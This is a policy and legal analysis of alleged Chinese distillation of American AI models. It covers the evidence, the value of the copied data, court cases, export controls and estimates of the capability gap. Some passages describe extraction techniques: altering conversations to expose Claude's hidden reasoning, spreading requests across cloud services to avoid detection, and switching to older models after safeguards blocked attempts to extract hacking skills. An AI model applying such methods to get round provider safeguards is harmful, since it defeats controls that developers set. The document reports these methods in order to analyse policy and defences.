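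Anthropic alleges that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's responses as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Xiaomi also passed their users' conversations to Claude, and that these included names, email addresses and company data. This would be a serious breach for a company that chose a Chinese model to keep its data away from Anthropic, whether or not it improved Kimi's abilities.

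OpenAI and Google have published less detailed accounts. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Wildeford and Bearman add in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI saw attempts to recreate the whole process of training a model. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning but did not name those responsible, as CNAS notes.

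### How far to trust the accusations

All these numbers come from the companies that say they were the victims. Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and other technical signs, and that in some cases other companies saw the same users on their systems. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check the account records. Anthropic also competes with these developers and uses distillation as an argument for tighter controls on chips.

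The US government supports the accusations. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a public warning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). They accused the six of systematically mining American models, including Gemini and xAI's Grok, since 2024. It is unclear how much of the accusation rests on the agencies' own evidence and how much on what the American companies told them.

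China's commerce ministry says the American government's charge has no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Moonshot has denied distilling Fable 5. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about a later accusation.

Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, and the Hindustan Times reports a measurable resemblance to American models. This is weaker evidence of distillation than it sounds, because the internet now contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and Claude, and a developer that trains on public web pages will pick up some of it without using an American API.

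Little public evidence supports the claim that Kimi K3 learned from Fable 5. Fable 5 came out only in June, Commerce cut off most foreign users for almost three weeks, and K3 appeared on 16 July. That left Moonshot very little time to collect responses and train on them, even if resellers kept some access open. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes another obstacle, a filter in place since Fable 5's launch that detects distillation and sends suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8.

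Anthropic's September report also points to the older models. Most of the requests that Moonshot forwarded in the ten-day period went to Opus, and the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to particular developers targeted Opus-class models. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, found the defences too strong and turned to Opus 4.6. If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot may well have improved K3 by distilling Claude, probably Opus.

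### How much the copying is worth

In February, after Anthropic's first disclosure, Lambert wrote that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The data set used to train Olmo 3 by imitation contained about 20 billion tokens, and he considered ten times that size very reasonable. He concluded that the copied data could meaningfully improve a model's later training but was not a crucial factor in the Chinese developers' abilities.

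Data on this scale is cheap compared with original research. If all of it had been Opus 4.6 output at the list price of $25 per million tokens, it would have cost about $4 million to $10 million, excluding the prompts. Wildeford and Bearman cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic had together spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. The distillers got good examples of what that research had produced, though not all of its results.

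CNAS draws a stronger conclusion from the same numbers. It compares Lambert's total with the roughly 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used when it trained R1 by imitation. CNAS argues that the copied data, even divided among three companies, would exceed that set "by orders of magnitude". An equal split gives each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as much. But the shares were unequal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's exchanges came to less than 4 billion tokens, fewer than R1's data set contained.

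The September figures make a considerably stronger case that distillation matters. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times the total in the February report. DeepSeek had gone from 150,000 exchanges to 12.1 million in two weeks. Some of this volume is repetition, because a long coding session resends the earlier conversation with each new request. But Lambert's argument that the amounts were small no longer applies to these companies. His argument about reinforcement learning still holds, since no amount of Claude's text can replace a model's own attempts.

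The other evidence that CNAS offers is indirect. It argues that companies in one of China's most competitive markets would be unlikely to run distillation campaigns that gained them nothing. That is a fair inference, but it shows only that distillation is worth its price, which is low. CNAS also quotes a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It notes that China has few companies selling expert-written training data, which might mean that developers get such data from American models. But distillation could just as well be the reason the industry is weak. Few developers will pay Chinese mathematicians to write answers while a reseller offers Claude's cheaply, but they could start if that supply ended.

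Zhang's admission about ByteDance is the most direct evidence from inside a Chinese company. ByteDance has far more money than the startups and still lost ground after giving up distillation. However, one company's experience isn't enough to separate the effect of that decision from the effects of everything else it did.

Properly measuring how much distillation transfers would require training the same large model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and only the Chinese developers have the necessary models and data. Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation contributed. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag further behind on abstract puzzles. This could be because technical skills are easier to copy, or because the developers spend scarce computing power on the skills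 that customers pay for. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions against the distillers, concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed".

Estimates of how many months distillation saves Chinese developers are uncertain for the same reason. Judging by how distillation works, an American slowdown would first leave Chinese developers with fewer new examples to imitate and weaker graders for reinforcement learning. They would keep their pre-trained models, their chips and everything they had already copied.

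### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the main change to the company's API. Customers already received Claude's reasoning only as an encrypted block of data, which their software sends back with the next request so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Distillers had learned to alter the surrounding conversation to make Claude reveal the reasoning. Anthropic now rejects the request if the conversation differs from the one that produced the reasoning. On several newer models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it.

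The rule covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Opus 5.5 and other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it found the most abuse there. The rule also affects honest customers. Many programs shorten a long conversation or swap tools halfway through, so their developers have had to either rewrite them or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens.

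Filters also screen for requests meant to extract reasoning. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, to make repeated attempts expensive. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign.

On 12 October Anthropic announced that these measures had left distillers with 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company also said that its safety system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. OpenAI has reported similar success in a test of its own defences. Its testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1% of attempts, down from 54%, according to ChinaTalk.

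Anthropic's figure comes from its own evaluation, and a company can only count the harvesting it detects. The figure also covers only reasoning tokens, while final answers and the commands that a coding agent sends to a customer's computer remain visible. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

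Detection is harder when customers reach Claude through a cloud company. CNAS notes that Amazon promises customers not to share their prompts or the responses with the model's developer, so Anthropic can see little of what happens there. A distiller can also spread its requests over several services, so that each company sees only part of the campaign. Anthropic's new check on reasoning applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services, but spotting a pattern across them would require the companies to share more information than their contracts and privacy rules now allow.

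Anthropic says its defences have led it to turn away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and the Hindustan Times puts the possible loss at 5% to 7% of revenue. At the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was on course for in August, that would be roughly $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion, more than a hundred times the estimated price of a set of safety tests. No law required Anthropic to accept this loss, and it did so partly to protect its lead over the companies it was turning away.

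Lambert doubted in February that anyone could fully stop distillation while the best models were available through an API. If the danger were extreme, he wrote, developers would offer those models only inside their own products, but he didn't expect any leading company to give up its API soon. Anthropic has taken the lesser step of limiting who can use its most capable models. By September it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

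## Whether copying a model is unlawful, and what can be done about it

No American law specifically forbids training a model on a competitor's outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid it in their terms of service. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that all three have concluded that Chinese developers broke those terms (Toner, 2026). The companies can close accounts without going to court, but to stop the finished model from competing with theirs, they would need a legal claim against the company that trained it.

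### Contract and copyright

An American company can sue for damages when a customer breaks its terms of service, but the lawsuit would be difficult. The account may belong to a reseller using a false name, in which case the developer that trained on the outputs signed no contract with the company. The loss is also hard to calculate, because nobody has measured how much the copied outputs improved the rival model. Even if the American company won, it would have to collect the money from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

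Some copiers avoid the contract because they never agree to the terms of service. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers buy logs of conversations that other people have had with American models through legitimate accounts. The seller may still have broken the terms.

Unlike a contract, copyright binds people who have signed nothing, but it mostly doesn't apply to distillation, because American copyright protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture that its owner said a machine had made by itself. The office also holds that writing a prompt is generally not enough to make someone the author of the response. Anyone who did contribute enough would usually be the customer, not the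 AI company. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI did write their companies' software, but a distiller never sees it.

Even if the outputs were protected by copyright, training on them might be lawful. In 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. A judge in Delaware found no fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where a startup had used a competitor's summaries of court cases to train a rival legal search tool. That case resembles distillation more closely, since both involve building a competing product from a rival's text, although the summaries were written by human editors.

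### Trade secrets and computer access

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, including misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. Claude's ordinary answers are unlikely to qualify for protection because Anthropic sells them to the public. Its hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate, and a distiller who opens a false account and uses deceptive prompts to extract it has arguably acquired it by misrepresentation. Toner suggests that distillation could also count as improper acquisition if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

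The case that helps Anthropic most is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife ran a public website that gave free life insurance quotes, and a competitor used an automated program to collect more than 43 million of them in four days. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be misappropriation, even though each quote was public. A court could treat millions of exchanges with Claude the same way. However, Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, whereas Claude composes each response for the customer who asked. The distiller would argue that it had only studied how a product behaves.

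The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken the Act when he searched a database in exchange for a bribe, because his job gave him access to that database. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid Claude account probably doesn't commit a computer crime by using the answers for a forbidden purpose. A customer who returns under a false name after Anthropic has closed the account is easier to prosecute or sue. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it.

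These claims are largely untested against distillers. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) says computer-access and trade-secret laws are probably inadequate against industrial-scale extraction. The House Select Committee on China calls the practice theft, but concedes that it uses the word broadly and that existing law does not always clearly cover newer conduct.

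### Stealing the weights or the code

The law is much clearer when someone takes a company's files. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had taken more than 1,000 files about the systems Google uses to train its AI while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. It was the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

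The most valuable thing to steal is the file of model weights. Toner estimates that a leading model's file takes up several terabytes, so stealing it is difficult but possible. A thief with the weights has the model's full abilities and can alter it freely, without repeating the months of research or training. A distiller, by contrast, gets examples for improving its own model. Toner also notes that a valuable research idea may fit in a single sentence, which a hacker can read in a company's messages or an employee can remember after changing jobs. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how it builds its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers.

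Trade-secret law covers all these thefts, though it can't recover what the thief has learned. This is one reason Toner warned senators against measures aimed only at distillation. A company that reassigns its security staff to look for distillers may have fewer people watching for intruders, or for Chinese hackers who use its models in attacks.

### The Trade Commission's limit to physical articles

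A company can ask the US International Trade Commission to exclude an import if it can show that the product depends on stolen trade secrets. Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 gives the commission this power, and covers patents, copyrights and, as the law firm Finnegan notes, some claims of trade-secret theft. The commission can have customs officers stop the product at the border, so the company doesn't have to collect damages abroad. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit let the commission exclude Chinese railway wheels made with an American company's secret process, even though the theft happened in China.

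The same court's decision in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* blocks this route for almost every AI model. ClearCorrect made transparent braces. Its office in Pakistan designed the intended position of each patient's teeth and sent the design over the internet to the United States, where the company made the braces from it. Managing IP's *Federal Circuit rules on ITC jurisdiction in ClearCorrect* explains that Align Technology, a competitor, accused ClearCorrect of importing files that infringed its patents. Section 337 applies to the importation of "articles", and the commission had decided that these included digital files, but the court disagreed.

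In November 2015 the Federal Circuit ruled two to one that "articles" in Section 337 does not include electronic transmissions. It refused to rehear the case in March 2016, according to Klarquist's *Patent Defenses*. Section 337 therefore covers software that enters the country on a physical medium but not software that enters electronically, according to a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

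The commission therefore has no power over customers who download Kimi K3 from abroad or use Moonshot's API. It might be able to exclude a hard drive holding K3's weights, or a robot with the model installed, if Anthropic proved that K3 contained its trade secrets. But nobody needs to import K3 on a hard drive, since customers can download it. A case also usually takes more than a year, and by then Moonshot would probably have released a newer model.

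Congress could change the result by defining "articles" to include digital files. The commission probably can't do so itself, because the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024. Even with a new definition, a border order would work badly for open weights that American companies had already downloaded. Anthropic would still have to prove the trade-secret claim.

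### What the Entity List can do

The Entity List restricts only exports to listed foreign developers, so Americans can still download and run their models. Suppliers need a licence to send these developers American chips, software or technology, and Commerce may refuse applications by default. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, has proposed stopping imports from listed Chinese companies, which would require a separate measure.

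Zhipu is the best example. Commerce listed it in January 2025, and it went on releasing open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's latest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The listing did not keep Zhipu's models out of the United States. It may still have slowed the company, since nobody knows how good its models would have been with easier access to American chips.

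Listing Moonshot or DeepSeek now might not add much pressure, because other rules already restrict the chips they can buy. Eastland reported in December that Nvidia had stopped selling its H200, the most advanced chip it could send to China under licence (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). But Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, and a listing could cut a developer off from those chips. It would also make American cloud companies check whether they were dealing with the developer or its affiliates.

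*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, Commerce had listed no company for distillation. In April, the House Select Committee on China had recommended that Commerce consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The committee also wanted Congress to treat adversarial distillation as a controlled transfer of technology, which could bring some API use under export law. Enforcing that would still require identifying who was behind an account, and a customer who lies about its identity is unlikely to apply for a licence.

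### What sanctions would require

Blocking sanctions reach further than the Entity List. They freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it, which would affect payments, hosting contracts and licences. In July, after K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened such sanctions against laboratories that had built their models on "theft". The president could impose them under IEEPA's emergency powers without first proving a trade-secret claim in court. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) warns that they would raise difficult questions for American companies whose products run on Chinese open weights. IEEPA's exception for informational materials might also protect the weights.

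A separate law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, applies to foreign persons who knowingly commit, or benefit from, significant theft of an American's trade secrets. The theft must also threaten U.S. national security, foreign policy, economic health, or financial stability. The president must impose at least five sanctions from a list on a company that meets these conditions, unless he waives them in the national interest.

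It is difficult to show that distillation is trade-secret theft. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that Congress settle the question by declaring that entities the government identifies as attackers have engaged in such theft. This would make sanctions easier to impose, but it would skip the question of whether the copied outputs contained a secret, which a court would normally examine first.

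### The government's response in April 2026

At the Senate's hearing, "Stealth Stealing", on 22 April, Toner testified that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation, but that other causes of China's progress, including its researchers' own innovations, were at least as important. She asked the Justice Department to clarify that American developers may cooperate against distillers. The developers already share some information, but their lawyers advise them to limit it because competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another.

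The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum to federal agencies, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It named no companies (Defense One, 2026). Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them improve their defences and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. He also recognised that distillation has legitimate uses. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

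IAPS criticises the memorandum for omitting chips, which distillers need in order to train on what they collect, and for not specifying penalties. Just Security's article defends leaving the penalties open, because the government can offer to withhold sanctions if the developers stop distilling. That offer is useful only if Chinese companies expect sanctions otherwise, and by the autumn they had seen several public accusations but no listing.

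### Bills in Congress

The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to none. As introduced, the bill would have the government:

- identify foreign organisations that conduct "model extraction attacks", or sell the accounts for them, within 180 days
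- publish a list of attackers
- vote on adding attackers to the Entity List
- have the option of imposing blocking sanctions under IEEPA.

The House Select Committee on China found that one Chinese reseller, CloseAI, advertised access for "model distillation training", and that another, Chatfire, handled more than $1 million of API use a day. But the required vote on the Entity List covers only attacks that occur after the government finishes its first assessment, so the campaigns of 2026 could lead to sanctions but would not by themselves trigger the vote.

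The bill defines an attack very broadly. It covers anyone who gets around access controls or uses false credentials to extract a closed American model's abilities for training, and anyone who merely breaks terms of service that forbid such training. The Center for Data Innovation objects to relying on terms of service, because a company can rewrite them whenever it likes and each change could alter who is liable to federal sanctions. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. The same critics want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list, so that it does not just repeat what American developers tell it.

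Although its sponsors are concerned about China, the bill as introduced also defines any foreign person who conducts an extraction attack as an "entity of concern". A French startup that trained on Claude's outputs in breach of Anthropic's terms could therefore be listed, but an American startup that did the same could not.

Neither chamber had passed the bill by late April, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was not among the three measures, all on chips and chipmaking equipment, that Eastland said in early December congressional leaders had agreed to include. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

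A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST and the industry define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced it on 22 October, and it went to the House science committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Because the bill contains no penalties for distillers, it is easier to agree on, but it would rely on the defences American developers are already building.

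### China's threat of countermeasures

China rejects the accusations. In September it promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese developers, Tom's Hardware reported. It did not specify the countermeasures, but a dispute in 2025 gives some idea of the harm they could do. After Commerce extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms, China announced wide new export controls on rare earths, minerals that many electronics and weapons need. Both governments suspended those measures that November. An American president deciding whether to list Moonshot would have to consider the risk to industries unrelated to AI.

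### Incentives to invest

The economic case against copying is much like the case for patents. Suppose a model costs F to develop and earns a profit of m each month until a rival offers a close substitute, L months later. The investment pays if

m × L > F.

In an invented example, a developer spends $3 billion on a model and earns a profit of $500 million for each month it leads, so it needs a lead of more than six months to make money overall. If distillation shortens the lead from eight months to five, an expected gain of $1 billion becomes a loss of $500 million. A copy can therefore do damage even if it never overtakes the original. One sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act told Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*) that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

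There is little sign so far that copying has stopped American companies from investing. Anthropic's revenue grew very fast during the summer in which it recorded the largest distillation campaigns against its models. The incentive argument therefore currently rests more on theory than on observed harm. It could still be right, because revenue might have grown even faster without the copies, and investors could become more cautious if leads keep getting shorter.

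Opponents of a ban reply that the leading companies also built their models from other people's work. Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books and agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over them. The judge had found the training lawful but not the pirated library. A company that relies on a broad right to learn from novels is in an awkward position when it denies others the right to learn from its chatbot. Anthropic can answer that its competitors lie about who they are to get Claude's outputs, then use them to build a direct substitute for Claude.

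Daily Maverick's *The elephant in the room* claims that American companies routinely distil one another's models, but it gives no source for its one specific example, about OpenAI. The evidence that they use Chinese models is better. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, generated early training data for its Inkling model using models that included Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Cursor's coding model is also built on a Moonshot model. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, so neither practice required false accounts. These examples show that American companies also save money by building on a competitor's work, but they do not excuse fraud.

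A general ban on distillation would hurt small developers most, because they can least afford to produce all their own training data. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that such a ban would be unenforceable and would protect two or three leading laboratories while hurting everyone else. He would instead impose sanctions for industrial-scale fraud. This approach is more convincing because it punishes the use of thousands of false accounts without making a common research technique illegal.

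A rule limited to fraud would still let developers buy conversation logs from legitimate users, and it might also let them buy expert-written training data from American companies. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms were already helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

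## How far Chinese developers trail, and how much they owe to US models

How much American developers lose to copying depends on how closely Chinese developers trail them and how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from copying. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The few analysts who have tried to isolate the effect of distillation think the gap would be roughly twice as long without it, but they have much less evidence for that than for the gap itself.

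### Measuring a gap in months

The gap between US and Chinese developers is usually measured backward, as the time since US developers first had the capability that Chinese developers have now. A forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to reach the current US level, so it requires a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated both after the release of Kimi K3. The backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking gap was 8.6 to 11 months, because on current trends Chinese developers would not match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April, until some time between late December 2026 and early March 2027.

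An overall gap also requires a way to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability score C and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a. It then finds the values that best fit all the known results through

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − d))).

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capability measure since 2023 has been American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The measure rates models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models can be compared without all being run on the same benchmarks, and a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than one on an easy benchmark.

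The gap also depends on when someone measures it. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on the index in July 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 that November. American developers had reached this level between 25 March, when Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that scored 144.0, and 16 April, when OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8. Alibaba's model was therefore three to four months behind at release and Moonshot's about seven, although their scores were almost the same. The gap grows with each month that passes until a Chinese developer releases a better model, so it is shortest just after a Chinese release, when people are also most likely to write that China has caught up.

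The scores are imprecise. scaling01 calculated 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the interval equals almost four months of progress.

### How the choice of benchmark changes the answer

By scaling01's calculation, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index, and Chinese developers do especially well at coding. They also have good reason to concentrate on the tests in such indexes. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that the results directly affect Z.ai's share price, though it adds that many developers around the world buy training data for benchmarks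 where they are behind.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the index in August 2026, against 63 for Claude Opus 5. By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap grew from three points to 18 partly because American developers had released better models and partly because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. Chinese models did worse on some of the new tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

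Many headlines give the gap as a percentage instead of in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared several methods in March and got results from 1.4% to 6.8%. It also found that developers' own scores run about five percentage points above verified ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

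These percentages are hard to interpret, though they suggest near-parity. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one on Arena in March by 1,503 points to 1,464, or 2.7%. Arena's scale works like chess ratings and has no meaningful zero, so the percentage is arbitrary. A 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons, but it doesn't measure how long the Chinese developer would need to catch up.

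### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

| Who made the estimate | Chinese models | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch index | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | CAISI's benchmarks | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's benchmarks | About 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
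| Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | Comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai, its developer, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old at the time. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, so much of the disagreement comes from how much weight each gives coding.

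UK AISI's estimates are the clearest sign that the gap narrowed. For most of 2025 the institute put the gap at six to ten months, and its new range is four to seven months. The new range is based only on cyber tasks, though NDTV presented it as a finding about AI in general.

The same lag in months can now mean a larger gap in capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by four months on average and by 8 points on the Epoch index, according to Epoch AI. American developers would need almost seven months to gain 8 points at the long-run rate of 14 points a year, but they seem to have moved faster than that in early 2026. A follower could therefore trail by fewer months without getting closer in capability.

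The newest figures don't show whether the gap is still shrinking. In September Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put open-weight Chinese models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November Tom's Hardware thought the gap might grow to nine months because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and to American models' reasoning. It gave no source for that number, but it cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had fewer advanced chips to use.

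### Models that American developers hold back

Estimates that use public release dates miss the time a finished model spends inside the company. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched it for selected organisations on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, a model of similar ability, in June. Dating this level of capability by its public release therefore puts it three and a half months after Anthropic's staff first had access to it.

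ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for unreleased American models, which would raise Epoch's average from seven months to nine. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so the correction should cover only the difference between the two countries' delays. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out, but the two-month figure is a personal estimate. scaling01 goes further and suggests that K3 seemed to catch up mainly because American companies were holding back their best models.

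### The Institute for Progress calculation

The best-known estimate of what Chinese developers gain from distillation comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. It starts from computing power. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describe its main steps:

1. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
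2. Judging by how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, this advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about half of that, or 6.5 months. Giving the Chinese developers four times as many chips would have the same effect.
4. This leaves a lead of 6.5 months, which is about what the benchmarks show.

The numbers fit a simple rule:

lead = k × log₂(R / M).

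R is the American advantage in computing power, M is the factor by which distillation effectively multiplies Chinese computing power, and k is the number of months each doubling of the advantage adds to the lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so k is 13 / 4, or 3.25 months. With M = 4, the effective advantage falls from 16 to 4, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

IFP had little evidence for estimating M, the factor by which distillation multiplies the value of Chinese chips. According to ChinaTalk, it relied on results such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, which took place under much better conditions than a company has when it distils Claude through false accounts. Distillation is worth 3.25 months if M is only two, and 9.75 months if M is eight.

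The estimate of R matters just as much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses a tenfold advantage, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a fivefold one. If the real gap is 6.5 months and each doubling accounts for 3.25 months, the rule attributes the following amounts to distillation and everything else that helps Chinese developers.

| American advantage in computing power | Lead from computing power alone | Months left to explain |
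|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 | 1 |
| 10 times | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| 16 times | 13 | 6.5 |
| 32 times | 16.3 | 9.8 |

With a fivefold advantage, distillation would hardly matter. But that figure compares whole countries, which each divide their chips among many companies and uses. IFP's ratio is more relevant to the frontier because it compares the leading developers. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, however, Heim argues that a chip shortage hurts a country's whole AI industry more than it hurts a single model, just as a manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product. Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, predicted in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but they did not do so on Epoch's index.

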